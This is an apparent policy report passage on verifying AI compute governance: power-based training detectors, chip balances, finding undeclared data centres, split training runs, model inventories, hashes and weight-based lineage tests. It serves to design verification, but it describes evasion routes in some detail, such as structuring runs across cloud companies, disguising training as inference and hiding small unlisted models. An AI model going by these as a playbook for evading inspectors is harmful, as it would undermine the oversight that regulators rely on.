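- a program that does the forward and backward passes but no update;
- a non-AI calculation that repeats in a similar way;
- the cycling of a chip's own power controller;
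- inference requests that arrive at regular intervals.

Three detectors classified all five loads as training in at least 97% of the traces. The researchers chose these loads because they resemble training, so the result doesn't mean that most other work would be misclassified. But some honest operators will run work like this. Servers that only process prompts may produce such a power cycle, and so may a large batch of evaluations run overnight. A better detector wouldn't solve the problem, because no detector that measures only power can distinguish two jobs with the same power trace.

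Inspectors can't rely on total energy either. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* uses measurements on A100 chips to calculate how much hidden work a power meter would fail to rule out. In the worst case, it was 116% of the machine's peak capacity in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 100% because other formats can be faster. With the tightest restrictions on the operator, including re-running the declared work, it fell to 5.9%. If the same percentage held for the invented site of 100,000 chips, the hidden work over 90 days could reach about 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP, enough for more than four runs of 10^25 FLOP each.

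### False alarms across 100,000 chips

Suppose inspectors used Rahman and Tajdari's detector at a site where 100,000 chips did only permitted work. At a false-alarm rate of 3.06%, it would wrongly flag about 3,060 chips in each 30-second window, or about 8.8 million false alarms a day. If 1,000 of the chips were secretly training, it would flag about 989 of them along with 3,029 chips doing permitted work, so only a quarter of the flagged chips would be training. Kimpson's detector would also raise too many alarms at this scale. It raised one in 8.8 hours on a mostly idle chip, and if every chip at the site behaved like that one, there would be over 11,000 alarms an hour.

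Inspectors wouldn't act on single flags. A hidden run of 10^25 FLOP spread over 90 days would occupy about 3,200 chips, close to the number flagged by mistake at any moment. But the same 3,200 chips would be flagged repeatedly, and fast cables would connect them. If the mistakes were random, a chip doing other work would be flagged in about four of the 120 windows in an hour, while a chip that trained throughout would be flagged in almost all of them.

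Many errors aren't random. A detector that mistakes prompt processing for training will do so every time, on every chip that processes prompts, so watching for longer won't help. Inspectors would have to use a trial period to find the kinds of work that the detector misclassifies, then either adjust the detector to accept them or check them another way.

Kimpson and colleagues handled the random part by combining evidence over time. Each five-minute window gets a number p, roughly the share of training-free windows that score at least as high. The detector multiplies its running total by 1/(2√p) and raises an alarm when the total passes 1,000. A window with p = 0.01 multiplies the total by 5, while an ordinary window, with p near 1, halves it. Starting from a total of 1, five windows in a row at 0.01 would trigger the alarm. In 2,000 simulated days without a main training run, the detector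 raised three false alarms.

With one meter for every 1,000 chips, a site of 100,000 chips would need 100 meters. At the test's target rate of one false alarm per 1,000 meter-days, inspectors would investigate an innocent group of chips about once every ten days. That assumes the rate holds for smaller groups and for real inference, which researchers still need to test. At that rate, inspectors could follow up each alarm by re-running some of the work the operator had declared for those chips at that time.

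## How would undeclared sites and split training runs be found?

Meters and probes help only where an operator has let inspectors install them. If a developer trains a model in a building it never declared, inspectors have to find the building first. They can search for it and count a country's chips to see whether enough are missing to fill an undeclared site.

### The chip balance

The count works like the balance of nuclear material. Starting from the first sales of AI chips,

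missing chips = made + imported − exported − retired − found at declared sites.

Suppose a country has made 50,000 chips, imported 500,000, exported 60,000 and scrapped 20,000. It should still have 470,000. If inspectors find 455,000 at declared sites, 15,000 are unaccounted for. But if the import figure could be wrong by 5%, or 25,000 chips, there may be no missing chips. A hidden run of 10^25 FLOP spread over 90 days needs only about 3,200 chips, so inspectors would have to know imports to well within 1% to notice that many missing. For a company, inspectors would count purchases and rentals instead of manufacture and imports.

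A government could take most of these numbers from customs records and a chip registry. Outsiders have to estimate them, as Epoch AI does. It converts every chip into H100-equivalents (H100e) by comparing its peak speed with an H100's, so Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3. According to its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google owns around 5 million H100e, roughly a quarter of the world's total, which implies a total of about 20 million at the end of 2025.

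Epoch AI infers the number of those chips mainly from chip makers' revenue and average prices, not from a count. Chip makers record revenue when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a server maker, so the total may include chips months before they start running in a data centre. It excludes unsold stock. In April 2026, Epoch AI corrected a bookkeeping mistake that had inflated the total by around 1 million H100e, or 5%, which is more than its median estimate of all the chips smuggled into China.

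China's stock of AI compute is particularly uncertain. Chinese companies own just over 5% of the world total, or about 1 million H100e, through legal purchases and domestic production. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers added between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. Indictments and press investigations document nearly 300,000 of these. China could therefore have between 1.3 million and 2.6 million H100e. Future domestic production is easier to limit because high-bandwidth memory is scarce. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

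Epoch's ownership figures don't show which country a company's chips are in, which a national balance needs. They are also based on cumulative sales, so they seem to include chips that owners have since scrapped. Epoch's map of sites still omits more than half of global AI compute, but it has improved quickly. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that by September 2026 the map covered 44% of global AI compute at 86 sites, compared with the 15% of chips that Koopmanschap and Barten reported.

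Outsiders can thus show that hundreds of thousands of chips have left the official trade, but not whether another 3,200 are missing.

### Owners, operators and users

A chip's owner, the operator of its data centre and the developer that uses it are often three different companies. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Microsoft rents some chips from smaller cloud companies and rents them out to its own customers. Outside investors may also own part of the data centre. SpaceX trains its own models but also rents capacity to Anthropic and Google.

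Inspectors will count the same chips two or three times if each company in such a chain declares all the chips it controls or uses, and won't count them at all if each assumes that another has declared them. It would make sense for the owner to declare every chip once, with its location, and for operators and users to refer to that entry when they report what they run or rent.

Estimates of use are even rougher than estimates of ownership, because developers rarely disclose their chips. Epoch works mostly from power capacity and spending. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for December 2025:

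| Developer | Median (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| **Google DeepMind** | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| **Anthropic** | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| **Meta Superintelligence Labs** | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| **SpaceXAI** | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million, less than a third of the world's total. Even the estimate for OpenAI, which has disclosed its power capacity, could be off by about a quarter in either direction. An inspector could use such a figure to question a declaration that was wrong by half, but not one that left out 10% of the chips.

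Operators are hard to identify too, especially outside the United States. For *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2026), Richardson, Yi and colleagues collected public information on 775 existing and planned data-centre projects in 123 other countries, up to the third quarter of 2024. They found no named operator for 53% of the projects, which made up 36% of the total value. American companies operated 18% of the projects, which made up 48% of the total value. The large American share could help a US regulator, which can demand records from American operators even when the data centre is abroad.

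### Ten ways to look

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, describe ten methods and group them by the cooperation they require:

- A government can use remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence without the suspected country's consent.
- Inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers require access.
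- Location tracking and chips that report forbidden uses require an agreement with chip makers.

Inspections of chip factories would supply the first number in the chip balance. Wasil and colleagues also suggest challenge inspections, like those under the chemical weapons treaty, which let inspectors visit a suspicious site at short notice. Inspectors would first need a reason to suspect the site, and for an undeclared building that reason will usually come from one of the five methods that need no consent.

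How well these methods work depends on the size of the building. Epoch AI estimates that a whole data centre draws roughly twice as much power as its chips. At 700 watts per H100, the 3,200 chips for a 90-day run of 10^25 FLOP would need about 4.5 megawatts. A run a hundred times larger would need 320,000 chips and about 450 megawatts. The sizes in this table are rough judgements, because no known published test has had analysts search for an AI data centre that its owner was trying to hide.

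| Evidence | Site it could probably find | What it could confuse with an AI site |
|---|---|---|
| **Satellite images** | 100 megawatts or more; smaller ones with luck | An ordinary data centre with similar cooling |
| **Thermal images** | Unknown minimum | Any factory or power plant that gives off similar heat |
| **Power connections** | Tens of megawatts | An ordinary data centre or other heavy user |
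| **Customs records** | One with many thousands of imported chips | Imports of ordinary servers, or goods in transit |
| **Purchase and bank records** | One with about $100 million of chips | A cloud company's normal buying |
| **Staff and whistleblowers** | Any size, if somebody talks | Permitted work that an employee misunderstands |

Epoch's map is the best evidence of what satellite images can find. Its researchers find sites through news, satellite images and earlier research, then estimate their capacity from cooling equipment, permits and company disclosures. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that construction takes between just over a year and about 3.6 years. That gives analysts many chances to photograph a site before it opens. If the world total is still at least 20 million H100e, the 86 sites hold an average of at least 100,000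 each, about 30 times what the small run needs.

The map probably overstates how well analysts would do against a secret site, which would have no press coverage and perhaps no public permits. Analysts can still estimate the computing capacity of some sites in less open countries. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre. But while analysts can use rooftop coolers to estimate how much heat a building can shed, they can't tell from the coolers whether AI chips produce that heat.

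Wasil and colleagues consider infrared images particularly promising because chips turn their electricity into heat, which is difficult to mask. Infrared images might also show whether a finished building is in use. Like ordinary photographs, though, they are poor at showing what the building is used for, since a megawatt of heat looks much the same whether it comes from AI chips, web servers or machinery.

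Grid companies can often tell investigators about a site before it is built, because a large user has to ask for a connection. A request for 450 megawatts would stand out almost anywhere, but one for 4.5 megawatts could come from a modest factory. Total consumption is harder to interpret. *Malaysian data centres guzzle more power as temperatures soar* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that data centres' share of Malaysia's electricity reached a record 9.3% in the second week of August 2026, compared with an average of 7% for the year. The head of the country's Energy Commission blamed hot weather, which makes cooling systems work harder, but an investigator looking only at the power figures might have concluded that Malaysia had gained a third more chips.

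Customs records have already produced a lead. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. At $30,000 per H100, the $3.2 billion difference is enough for about 107,000 chips, or fewer if it also covers the rest of each server. Trade figures can also differ for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third country. Investigators can use the comparison to choose a trade route to examine, but not to locate the building that received the chips.

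Governments could require banks to flag large purchases of AI hardware, much as banks report suspected money laundering. The 3,200 chips in the small run would cost about $96 million. A payment that large would stand out if an unknown trading company made it, but it would be routine for a cloud company, so investigators would also need to know where the buyer planned to install the chips.

Whistleblowers can reveal an undeclared site of any size. Wasil and colleagues suggest rewarding them as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties. The commission paid $83 million to three people who reported misuse of customers' money at Merrill Lynch. A technician in an AI data centre would recognise the chips but might not know whether anyone had declared them, so a reporting channel should accept an address alone and let inspectors check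 it against the list of declared sites.

None of these methods is likely to find a 4.5-megawatt site reliably. Together they have a good chance of finding a 450-megawatt one, which would need years of construction, a large power supply and nearly $10 billion of chips.

### Malaysia's disclosure plan

Malaysia plans to collect several of these records by law. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 12 November 2026 that data centres would have to disclose their electricity use and the number of GPUs they import, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). The government also wants to know each site's location, operator and the large cloud companies behind it. Malaysia has approved 117 data-centre projects, of which 55 are running. Johari said some parties had rented space in local data centres, imported GPUs and later re-exported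 them.

With both figures, officials could notice when a site's power use doesn't match its chip imports. A site that had imported 8,000 H100s should draw roughly 11 megawatts at full load. If it drew only three, officials could ask why, though the reason might be innocent, since chips often wait months for installation. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* argues that nobody can accurately calculate a chip count from power alone, because chips rarely draw exactly their rated power and cooling needs differ between buildings. The minister didn't say whether operators would have to report chip models and serial numbers, or whether officials would inspect the sites.

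He later narrowed the plan so that only GPUs subject to US export controls will need to be disclosed, according to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026). This suits a government worried about American sanctions, but it weakens the comparison with power use, because unreported chips will also draw electricity. Officials could then fail to notice that controlled chips are missing from a site that uses both kinds.

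The ministry doesn't yet have details of the data centres' customers in China. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, said most operators had signed confidentiality agreements with their clients. The government expects to put the bill before Parliament in 2027. Even if it passes, Malaysia will need inspections to find out how many of the imported chips are still in the country.

### Runs divided among cloud companies

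A developer can also avoid needing a hidden site by dividing a training run among ordinary cloud companies, each of which sees only a small job. Researchers call this compute structuring, after the practice of splitting bank deposits to stay below a reporting limit. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) says it is relatively easy for one cloud company to notice a run spread over its own data centres, but much harder for several companies to notice a run split among them if they don't share data.

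Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, argue that sharing would solve most of the problem. They assume that cloud companies verify their customers' identities and record each job's computing, duration and network traffic. The companies report large jobs to each other or to a regulator, using a code for each customer instead of a name. The check then has two stages:

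1. Each company compares a job with three limits, for total operations, speed and the bandwidth between servers. A job above all three counts as training, and a job above only some of them as potential training.
2. The regulator adds up each customer's training and potential training across all the companies. It combines jobs that ran one after another, and simultaneous jobs that exchanged a lot of data. If the total or the combined speed is high enough for a frontier model, inspectors investigate.

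For a legal threshold of 10^26 FLOP, Seferis and Fist suggest a first-stage limit of 10^24 FLOP. If a customer ran 15 jobs of 8 × 10^24 FLOP in succession, each would be far below the legal threshold but above the first-stage limit. The regulator would add them up, find that the total of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP exceeded the legal threshold, and send inspectors.

The argument depends on the first stage working at every company. Rahman and Tajdari object that the defence fails if customers can disguise training as something else. Seferis and Fist anticipate this objection, arguing that a disguise can add activity to a job but can't reduce the computing it needs, so a large job will at least count as potential training. That is right about total operations, but counting every large job would make the list of suspects very long. About 390 H100s running at full speed for a month would reach 10^24 FLOP,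 and many honest companies use that many to answer customers' questions. To shorten the list, cloud companies would need to tell training from inference, so disguise would again be a problem.

Customer identity matters just as much, because subsidiaries with different codes would get separate totals unless the cloud companies had linked them. Seferis and Fist also assume that fewer than ten cloud companies can host frontier training, but Epoch lists dozens of smaller AI cloud companies, any of which could host part of a run. Developers that own their chips, such as Google, would not appear in any cloud company's records, so inspectors would have to account for their computing directly.

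### Training at distant sites

Parts of a training run that happen one after another only need to pass on the weights. Parts that run at the same time normally exchange updates after every step, which requires the fast connections found within a single site. With newer methods, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the copies are averaged, and the sites compress the data they send.

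Seferis and Fist expected the remaining traffic to give such a run away, because a frontier model is so large that even a thousandth of the usual data would be noticeable. They identify one exception, in which the parts train almost independently and barely communicate. Their evidence came from experiments on models of up to 1 billion parameters, and distributed training has grown a good deal since:

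| Period | Largest distributed training known | What it showed |
|---|---|---|
| **By mid-2025** | Models of up to 10 billion parameters | Start-ups could train across continents; in one run, INTELLECT-1, the sites synchronised only every 38 minutes |
| **2026** | Covenant-72B, with 72 billion parameters | Updates shrank 146-fold with negligible loss of quality, and the chips spent 94.5% of the time computing |

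*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* gives the figure for model size in 2025, and *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) gives the detail about INTELLECT-1. Rahman's *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) describes Covenant-72B, whose weights take up 144 gigabytes at two bytes each. An update of that size, compressed 146-fold, would be about one gigabyte, no more than an ordinary software download. Traffic volume is therefore a weaker clue than Seferis and Fist thought.

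These runs are still small. Training a 72-billion-parameter model takes about 4.3 × 10^23 FLOP per trillion tokens, so reaching 10^25 FLOP would take about 23 trillion tokens. Meta used 15.6 trillion for Llama 3.1. Nobody is known to have trained a frontier model over the ordinary internet. But Rahman's simulations suggest that a well-funded developer could pass today's legal thresholds using only sites too small for any proposed registration rule. The cost would rise steeply with the size of the run, but the estimates are uncertain because the simulations extrapolate well beyond Covenant-72B.

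Large companies might also split a training run across several big data centres. Rahman cites a 2025 study by Sevilla and Troynikov that found this feasible, with an example of 23 sites linked by 4,800 km of fibre and using 10 gigawatts of power in total. A rule applied to each building separately wouldn't catch such a run, but satellites could still find the sites because they would average over 400 megawatts each.

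The assumption that large training runs need one large site is already wrong for modest models and doubtful for models near the legal thresholds. It still holds fairly well at the frontier, where splitting a run among small sites would be very expensive. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that within a decade outsiders could lose the ability to detect frontier training by physical means. The largest known distributed model grew sevenfold between mid-2025 and 2026, so regulators shouldn't count on having that long.

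Splitting a run doesn't reduce the number of chips it needs, and slow connections usually increase it. A country's balance would be 10,000 chips short whether the missing chips sit in one building or in 500. Rahman therefore recommends tracking chips, forensic accounting and whistleblowing, none of which depends on finding a large building. He would also make operators register clusters above a threshold for total chip memory as well as speed, because memory limits the size of the model a small site can train.

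## What counts as one deployed model in an inventory?

Inspectors need a rule for counting models before they can say that an entry is missing, because a developer can honestly report the same set of files as one model or six. Models have no natural unit, unlike chips, which are separate objects and easy to count once inspectors have found them.

### One family, four counts

Suppose a developer trains a base model, makes five others from it, and sells some of them under three product names.

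| Weights file | How the developer made it | Product name | Service |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Base** | Main training run | None | None |
| **Chat version** | Fine-tuning the base | Assistant | Chat app |
| **Compressed copy** | Storing the chat version's weights in fewer bits | Assistant, at busy times | Chat app |
| **Small model** | Distillation from the chat version | Lite | Chat app |
| **Coding version** | Fine-tuning the base | Coder | Programming interface for other firms |
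| **Internal version** | Further training of the base | None | Staff only |

The developer has six weights files, or five if the inventory leaves out the base model because nobody runs it. The files form two lineages, because the small model started from new random weights while the others all descend from the base model. If distillation counts as descent, they form one lineage. The developer sells three products through two public services.

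Counting files is the most precise rule, since two files either have the same contents or they don't. But a plain list of files doesn't show which ones are related, and it grows quickly. A training run like Llama 3.1's, with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, leaves about a thousand files before any fine-tuning. A developer could report so many near-identical files as unrelated models that inspectors couldn't test them all. The rule also leaves out the software around the weights, even though the same file can behave quite differently with new standing instructions, a web browser or weaker filters. Cankaya therefore proposes that developers report this software, known as scaffolding, as well as the weights.

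If inspectors count by lineage, those thousand checkpoints become one model. But models in the same lineage can differ in important ways. Fine-tuning can make a model stop refusing dangerous requests, and a safety test of the chat version wouldn't reveal that this had happened to the internal version. Under this rule, a developer has a reason to present a much stronger model as another version of a listed one. The developer could also present a distilled model as a new one, since it shares no weights with its teacher.

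Customers can check a list of products, but the list omits the internal version and doesn't show that two different files share the name Assistant. A developer could also lengthen the list by selling one model under several names, or release a new model under an old name without changing the list.

Counting services works for a regulator that mainly wants a company to hold responsible. In the example, the chat app already uses three files, and the developer could add a dozen more without needing a new entry. A model that the developer releases only for download may not appear at all.

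The best solution is probably to give each file in use its own entry and record its lineage, products and services as fields. The developer in the example would then have five entries for running models and one for the base model they all derive from. Other checkpoints would need only a hash.

### What an entry should contain

Here is what an entry for the chat version might look like:

| Field | Example | What inspectors can do with it |
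|---|---|---|
| **Permanent number** | 0002 | Follow the model if its name changes |
| **Commitment to the weights** | A hash, handed over on 1 March | Check that a file on a server is the declared one |
| **Parent model** | 0001, the base | Trace the training back to its start |
| **Cumulative compute** | 3.02 × 10^25 FLOP, of which 3 × 10^25 went into the base | Compare it with legal thresholds and training records |
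| **Changes since the last entry** | Fine-tuned on conversations; can now browse the web | Decide whether to repeat safety tests |
| **Where it runs** | Two sites, up to 6,000 chips | Compare it with the sites' compute accounts |
| **Who can use it** | The public, as Assistant in the chat app | Try it as a customer would |
| **Start and retirement dates** | 1 April; still running | Notice late entries, and models still running after retirement |

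The compressed copy takes almost no computing to make, so its entry has to include its parent's total. Otherwise the developer would seem to have made a highly capable model with very little computing. The small model is harder to deal with because the European Commission doesn't count the training of its teacher. If the small model's own training and the answers it learned from took 2 × 10^24 FLOP, it would be well below the EU's threshold of 10^25. Its entry should still name the chat version as its teacher, so that inspectors can see the connection to a model at three times the threshold.

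Some models don't run at a fixed site. In July 2026, China's internet regulator announced that seven generative AI services running on phones had completed filing, according to a newsletter by the law firm Merits & Tree, *人工智能月刊* (2026). For these models, the location field could name the phones or apps that carry them.

A retirement date means only that the developer has stopped using the model. Nobody can prove that the developer deleted every copy, so retired entries should stay on the list. Keeping them there would also help inspectors notice if an entry disappeared without explanation. FedScoop reported that the US Justice Department's 2023 inventory included the FBI's use of Amazon Rekognition, an image-recognition service, but the 2024 inventory did not.

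### What a hash proves

SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit code, usually written as 64 characters. The words "hello" and "Hello" differ by a single bit as stored on a computer, but their codes begin with 2cf24dba and 185f8db3. The function splits a file into small blocks and mixes each one into the running result in 64 rounds. A change anywhere in the file, even to one weight in a trillion, therefore flips about half the bits of the final code.

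Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash. Trying files at random would take about 2^128, or 3 × 10^38, attempts. If a developer hands over the hash of a weights file in March and inspectors find a file with the same hash on a server in June, they know that it is the declared file and that it existed in March, even if they didn't see the weights then. At a gigabyte a second, hashing a terabyte of weights takes about 17 minutes.

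Different hashes don't prove that two models differ in any meaningful way. A developer could alter one weight without noticeably changing the model's answers, and the hash would be completely different. Saving the same weights in a different order or file format also changes the hash. Inspectors can therefore use a list of hashes to confirm that two entries are the same file, but they need tests of whether models are related to find out if two different files contain nearly the same model.

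A mismatch can also be an accident. Cankaya points out that a failed hash check doesn't show whether the cause was cheating, faulty evaluation software or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit. Both sides would have to agree beforehand how to investigate a failed check.

Regulators can avoid some false differences by fixing the order and number format in which developers write out the weights before hashing them. If developers also hashed each layer separately, inspectors could see, for instance, that only four of a model's 100 layers had changed since its last entry. Layer hashes don't help when fine-tuning has changed every layer slightly, as it often does.

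Even a perfect match proves only what is in the file. Inspectors still have to check that the server is using that file to answer requests, for example by re-running some of the server's work.

### China counts services

China's internet regulator publishes separate figures for services that have completed national filing and for applications that call a filed model, often another firm's. By the end of 2025 there were 748 filed services and 435 registered applications, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The regulator announced another 48 services and 46 applications for January and February (Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*, 2026), then 72 and 49 for March and April (Digital Policy Alert's next notice). If none have closed, the totals at the end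 of April were 868 services and 530 applications.

It makes sense to keep applications separate from models. Counting each application as a model would have raised the total at the end of 2025 by 58%, even though the applications run on models that somebody has already filed.

Neither figure gives the number of models, because a service can use several models or share one with other services. Officials sometimes refer to services as models. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026) calls the city's filed services "registered large models". It counts over 200 of them, or 30% of the national total, and 147 applications. It says the two categories together make up 35% of the national total. With MLex's totals, the combined share would be about 31%, so the city may have used a different date or definition.

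There is little evidence of how complete the list is. By July 2026, a government campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules, according to the newsletter Merits & Tree, about ten times the number of services and applications on the list in April. The newsletter doesn't give the number of these that were unfiled, and many may have broken other rules.

Some models may not need an entry. The analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that releasing a model's weights for download may not clearly count as providing a service to the public. A developer's widely used model could then have no entry, even though each company that built a public service on it had to file.

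### US agencies count uses

US federal agencies have to publish a yearly inventory of their AI "use cases", the purposes for which they use AI. One use case can involve several models, and several agencies can use the same model. The White House budget office's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) has agencies report some widely used commercial AI in a separate, consolidated report. The same chatbot might therefore appear in many individual entries or only in the consolidated report.

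Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports that the 2025 inventory has 3,611 individual entries, 105% more than the year before. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts the increase at 69%. Both are right, because agencies kept adding to the 2024 list after publishing it, which raised its total from 1,757 entries to 2,133.

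More than a quarter of the increase from 2,133 came from NASA, whose entries rose from 18 to 425. A NASA spokeswoman said that the agency's actual use of AI had not changed much and that it had begun to include research projects in its inventory, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

FedScoop also found that some agencies don't maintain the permanent numbers that would let readers track a renamed entry. Researchers at Brookings had to match entries by agency and name, and could match only a little over 1,000 between the 2024 and 2025 lists, about half of the 2024 total. The rest presumably include both discontinued and renamed projects, which are hard to tell apart without permanent numbers.

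The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, reviewed the accuracy of these inventories in *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) and found complete information in only five of 20 agencies' lists. Two agencies had listed projects that they later decided were not AI. Thirteen had left out required fields, according to Global Government Forum's *US agencies lack ‘comprehensive and accurate’ AI inventories, GAO report finds*. GAO recorded the stage of 346 of the 1,241 entries (28%) as unknown, so a reader couldn't tell whether those systems were planned or already running.

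A later audit, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), examined the AI inventory of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which had 126 active entries in June 2025. GAO found at least one quality problem in 62 of the inventory's entries. Nearly a tenth of entries lacked the system's status or stage. The IRS also listed some systems late, including a tool for spotting possible insider threats that it began in November 2022 but didn't list until June 2025.

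GAO also found that the IRS had left out several tools that its criminal investigators used to gather information online, and AI that a contractor, ID.me, used to verify taxpayers' identities. Officials responsible for missing entries knew about the inventory but didn't know that it covered AI from contractors. The officials managing the ID.me contract didn't know that the company was using AI. A developer's inventory could have similar gaps if one company trains a model and another runs it.

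GAO's auditors and the IRS also disagreed about how to count tools. The IRS used one entry for both a program that translates computer code and a chatbot that answers questions about code, arguing that staff use them in the same "scenario". GAO wanted two entries because the tools work independently, and separate entries would let the IRS weigh the benefits and risks of each. GAO's approach is better for an inspector, who would then have a separate entry to check if somebody replaced only one of the tools.

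The largest omission was the Small Business Administration's entire inventory. The agency published its first one in March 2026, although the requirement dates to 2020, according to another GAO report, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Officials couldn't find out why it was late because the agency had kept few records and the staff responsible had changed.

These agencies seem to have had little to gain from most of the errors. With so many innocent mistakes, inspectors would find it hard to prove that a missing entry was deliberate.

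### Banks count what could cause losses

Banks have kept inventories of their models for years, mostly statistical ones that estimate, for example, whether a borrower will repay a loan. In guidance issued in 2011, American regulators told banks to list a variation of a model separately if it needed its own validation, meaning a test of whether it works as intended, and to cross-reference it to the other variations. Under that rule, a bank would probably have needed separate entries for the chat, coding and internal versions in the example above, and perhaps for the compressed copy if compression changed its answers.

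Regulators replaced that guidance on 17 April 2026, and the new text doesn't contain this rule. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* describes an effective inventory as one with enough information to understand the risks of each model and of all the models together. It covers models under development as well as those in use, so a model can have an entry before anyone relies on it.

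The guidance is a weak precedent for AI developers, though. It doesn't cover generative AI or AI agents. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the national bank regulator, states that supervisors won't criticise a bank for failing to follow the guidance, and that it is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The regulators planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including generative AI.

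Supervisors generally keep their findings about individual banks confidential, so there are no public error rates to compare with GAO's. Neither the banking guidance nor the Chinese and federal inventories are known to require a hash of a model's weights.

### Models that only staff can use

A customer may notice if a developer leaves a public product off its list, but nobody outside the company would notice if the internal version in the example were missing, because they wouldn't know its name or be able to query it.

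The federal inventories suggest how much an exemption for internal or research use can leave out. In late 2024, the IRS had 107 entries in its internal inventory but published only 49, because agencies may withhold sensitive uses, some research and common commercial products. If NASA's use of AI was about the same in both years, its earlier list left out about 96% of it. An AI company could describe almost any internal use of a model as research, so an inventory with a research exemption might omit most internal models.

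Cankaya suggests that developers commit to a hash of every checkpoint during training and get approval before they deploy a model, even internally. Inspectors would then have the hash before anyone used the model. But the rules would have to define when testing ends and deployment begins. One option is to require an entry once a model has used 10,000 chip-hours in a month, which is about 14 chips running continuously. That would exclude brief experiments but probably include a model that writes code for hundreds of engineers.

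Inspectors could look for unlisted models while checking a site's compute accounts. If an unlisted model runs on 2,000 of a site's 100,000 chips, it uses 2% of capacity. That is no more than the standard error in the earlier accounting example, so the accounts alone wouldn't reveal it. But if the developer has to name an inventory entry for every job, inspectors can pick 300 chip-hours at random and re-run the work with the weights in the entries named. They would have a 99.8% chance of picking at least one chip-hour used by the unlisted model, and that model's outputs should differ from those of the model named. If the unlisted model ran on only 20 chips, the chance would fall to about 6%. Twenty H100s have enough memory to run a model with a trillion weights at one byte each, so a small team could use an unlisted model with little risk of detection by this method.

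For use on that scale, inspectors would depend more on people. They could ask employees which models they work with and compare the answers with the inventory. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has proposed putting independent evaluators inside AI companies, with continuing access to models in training. Zhao describes this as employee-level access. Such an evaluator could notice an internal model missing from the inventory, unless the company had also kept it from most of its staff.

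## How can a renamed or substituted model be recognised?

If a developer fine-tunes a listed model for an hour and gives it a new name, its hash no longer matches the one in the inventory. Inspectors then need a lineage test, a statistical test of whether one model descends from another. The opposite problem is model substitution, in which a company keeps the name but serves users a different model. Inspectors' chances of detecting either depend on whether they can read the weights, can only query the model, or can rerun its computations with the operator's help.

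### Comparing the weights

A fine-tuned model inherits an arrangement of weights that depends on the random values its parent started from. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) use this arrangement to test whether two models are related. Their null hypothesis, the assumption that the test may reject, is that the models were trained from independent random starting values.

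Each layer of a language model contains thousands of hidden units, small groups of weights that respond to different patterns in the text. The order of the units is arbitrary, so unit 1 in one model has no reason to resemble unit 1 in a model that somebody trained separately. In a fine-tuned copy, it does. The basic test has four steps:

1. Take the same layer from both models.
2. Pair each unit in one model with a unit in the other so that the pairs are as similar as possible overall.
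3. Measure how closely the pairs follow the original order, with unit 1 matching unit 1, unit 2 matching unit 2 and so on.
4. Convert the result into a p-value and combine the p-values from all the layers.

The measure in the third step is the rank correlation

r = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (h × (h² − 1)),

where h is the number of units and d is the difference between the positions of the two units in a pair. If every unit matches its counterpart, all the differences are zero and r is 1. For unrelated models, r should be close to 0. With only five units, a random pairing would come out in perfect order once in 120 tries. With thousands of units, this practically never happens.

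The p-value is the probability of getting at least this much agreement if the models were independent. A value of 0.6 is no evidence of a relationship, while one in a billion is overwhelming evidence. The p-value isn't the probability that the models are independent, and it doesn't measure how much of one model came from the other.

Zhu and colleagues tried the test on all 210 pairs of 21 public models with the same design as Meta's Llama 7B. It identified all 69 related pairs. The p-values they list for related pairs were below 10^-307, the smallest value their software could represent. Inspectors can therefore set a very strict limit. With the usual limit of 0.05, about seven of the 141 unrelated pairs would look related by chance, but with one in a billion, almost certainly none would.

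The test detected relationships between models even after heavy fine-tuning. One of the models, Llemma, had received 750 billion tokens of further training, 37.5% as many as were used to train Llama 2. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, descends from Llama 2 70B.

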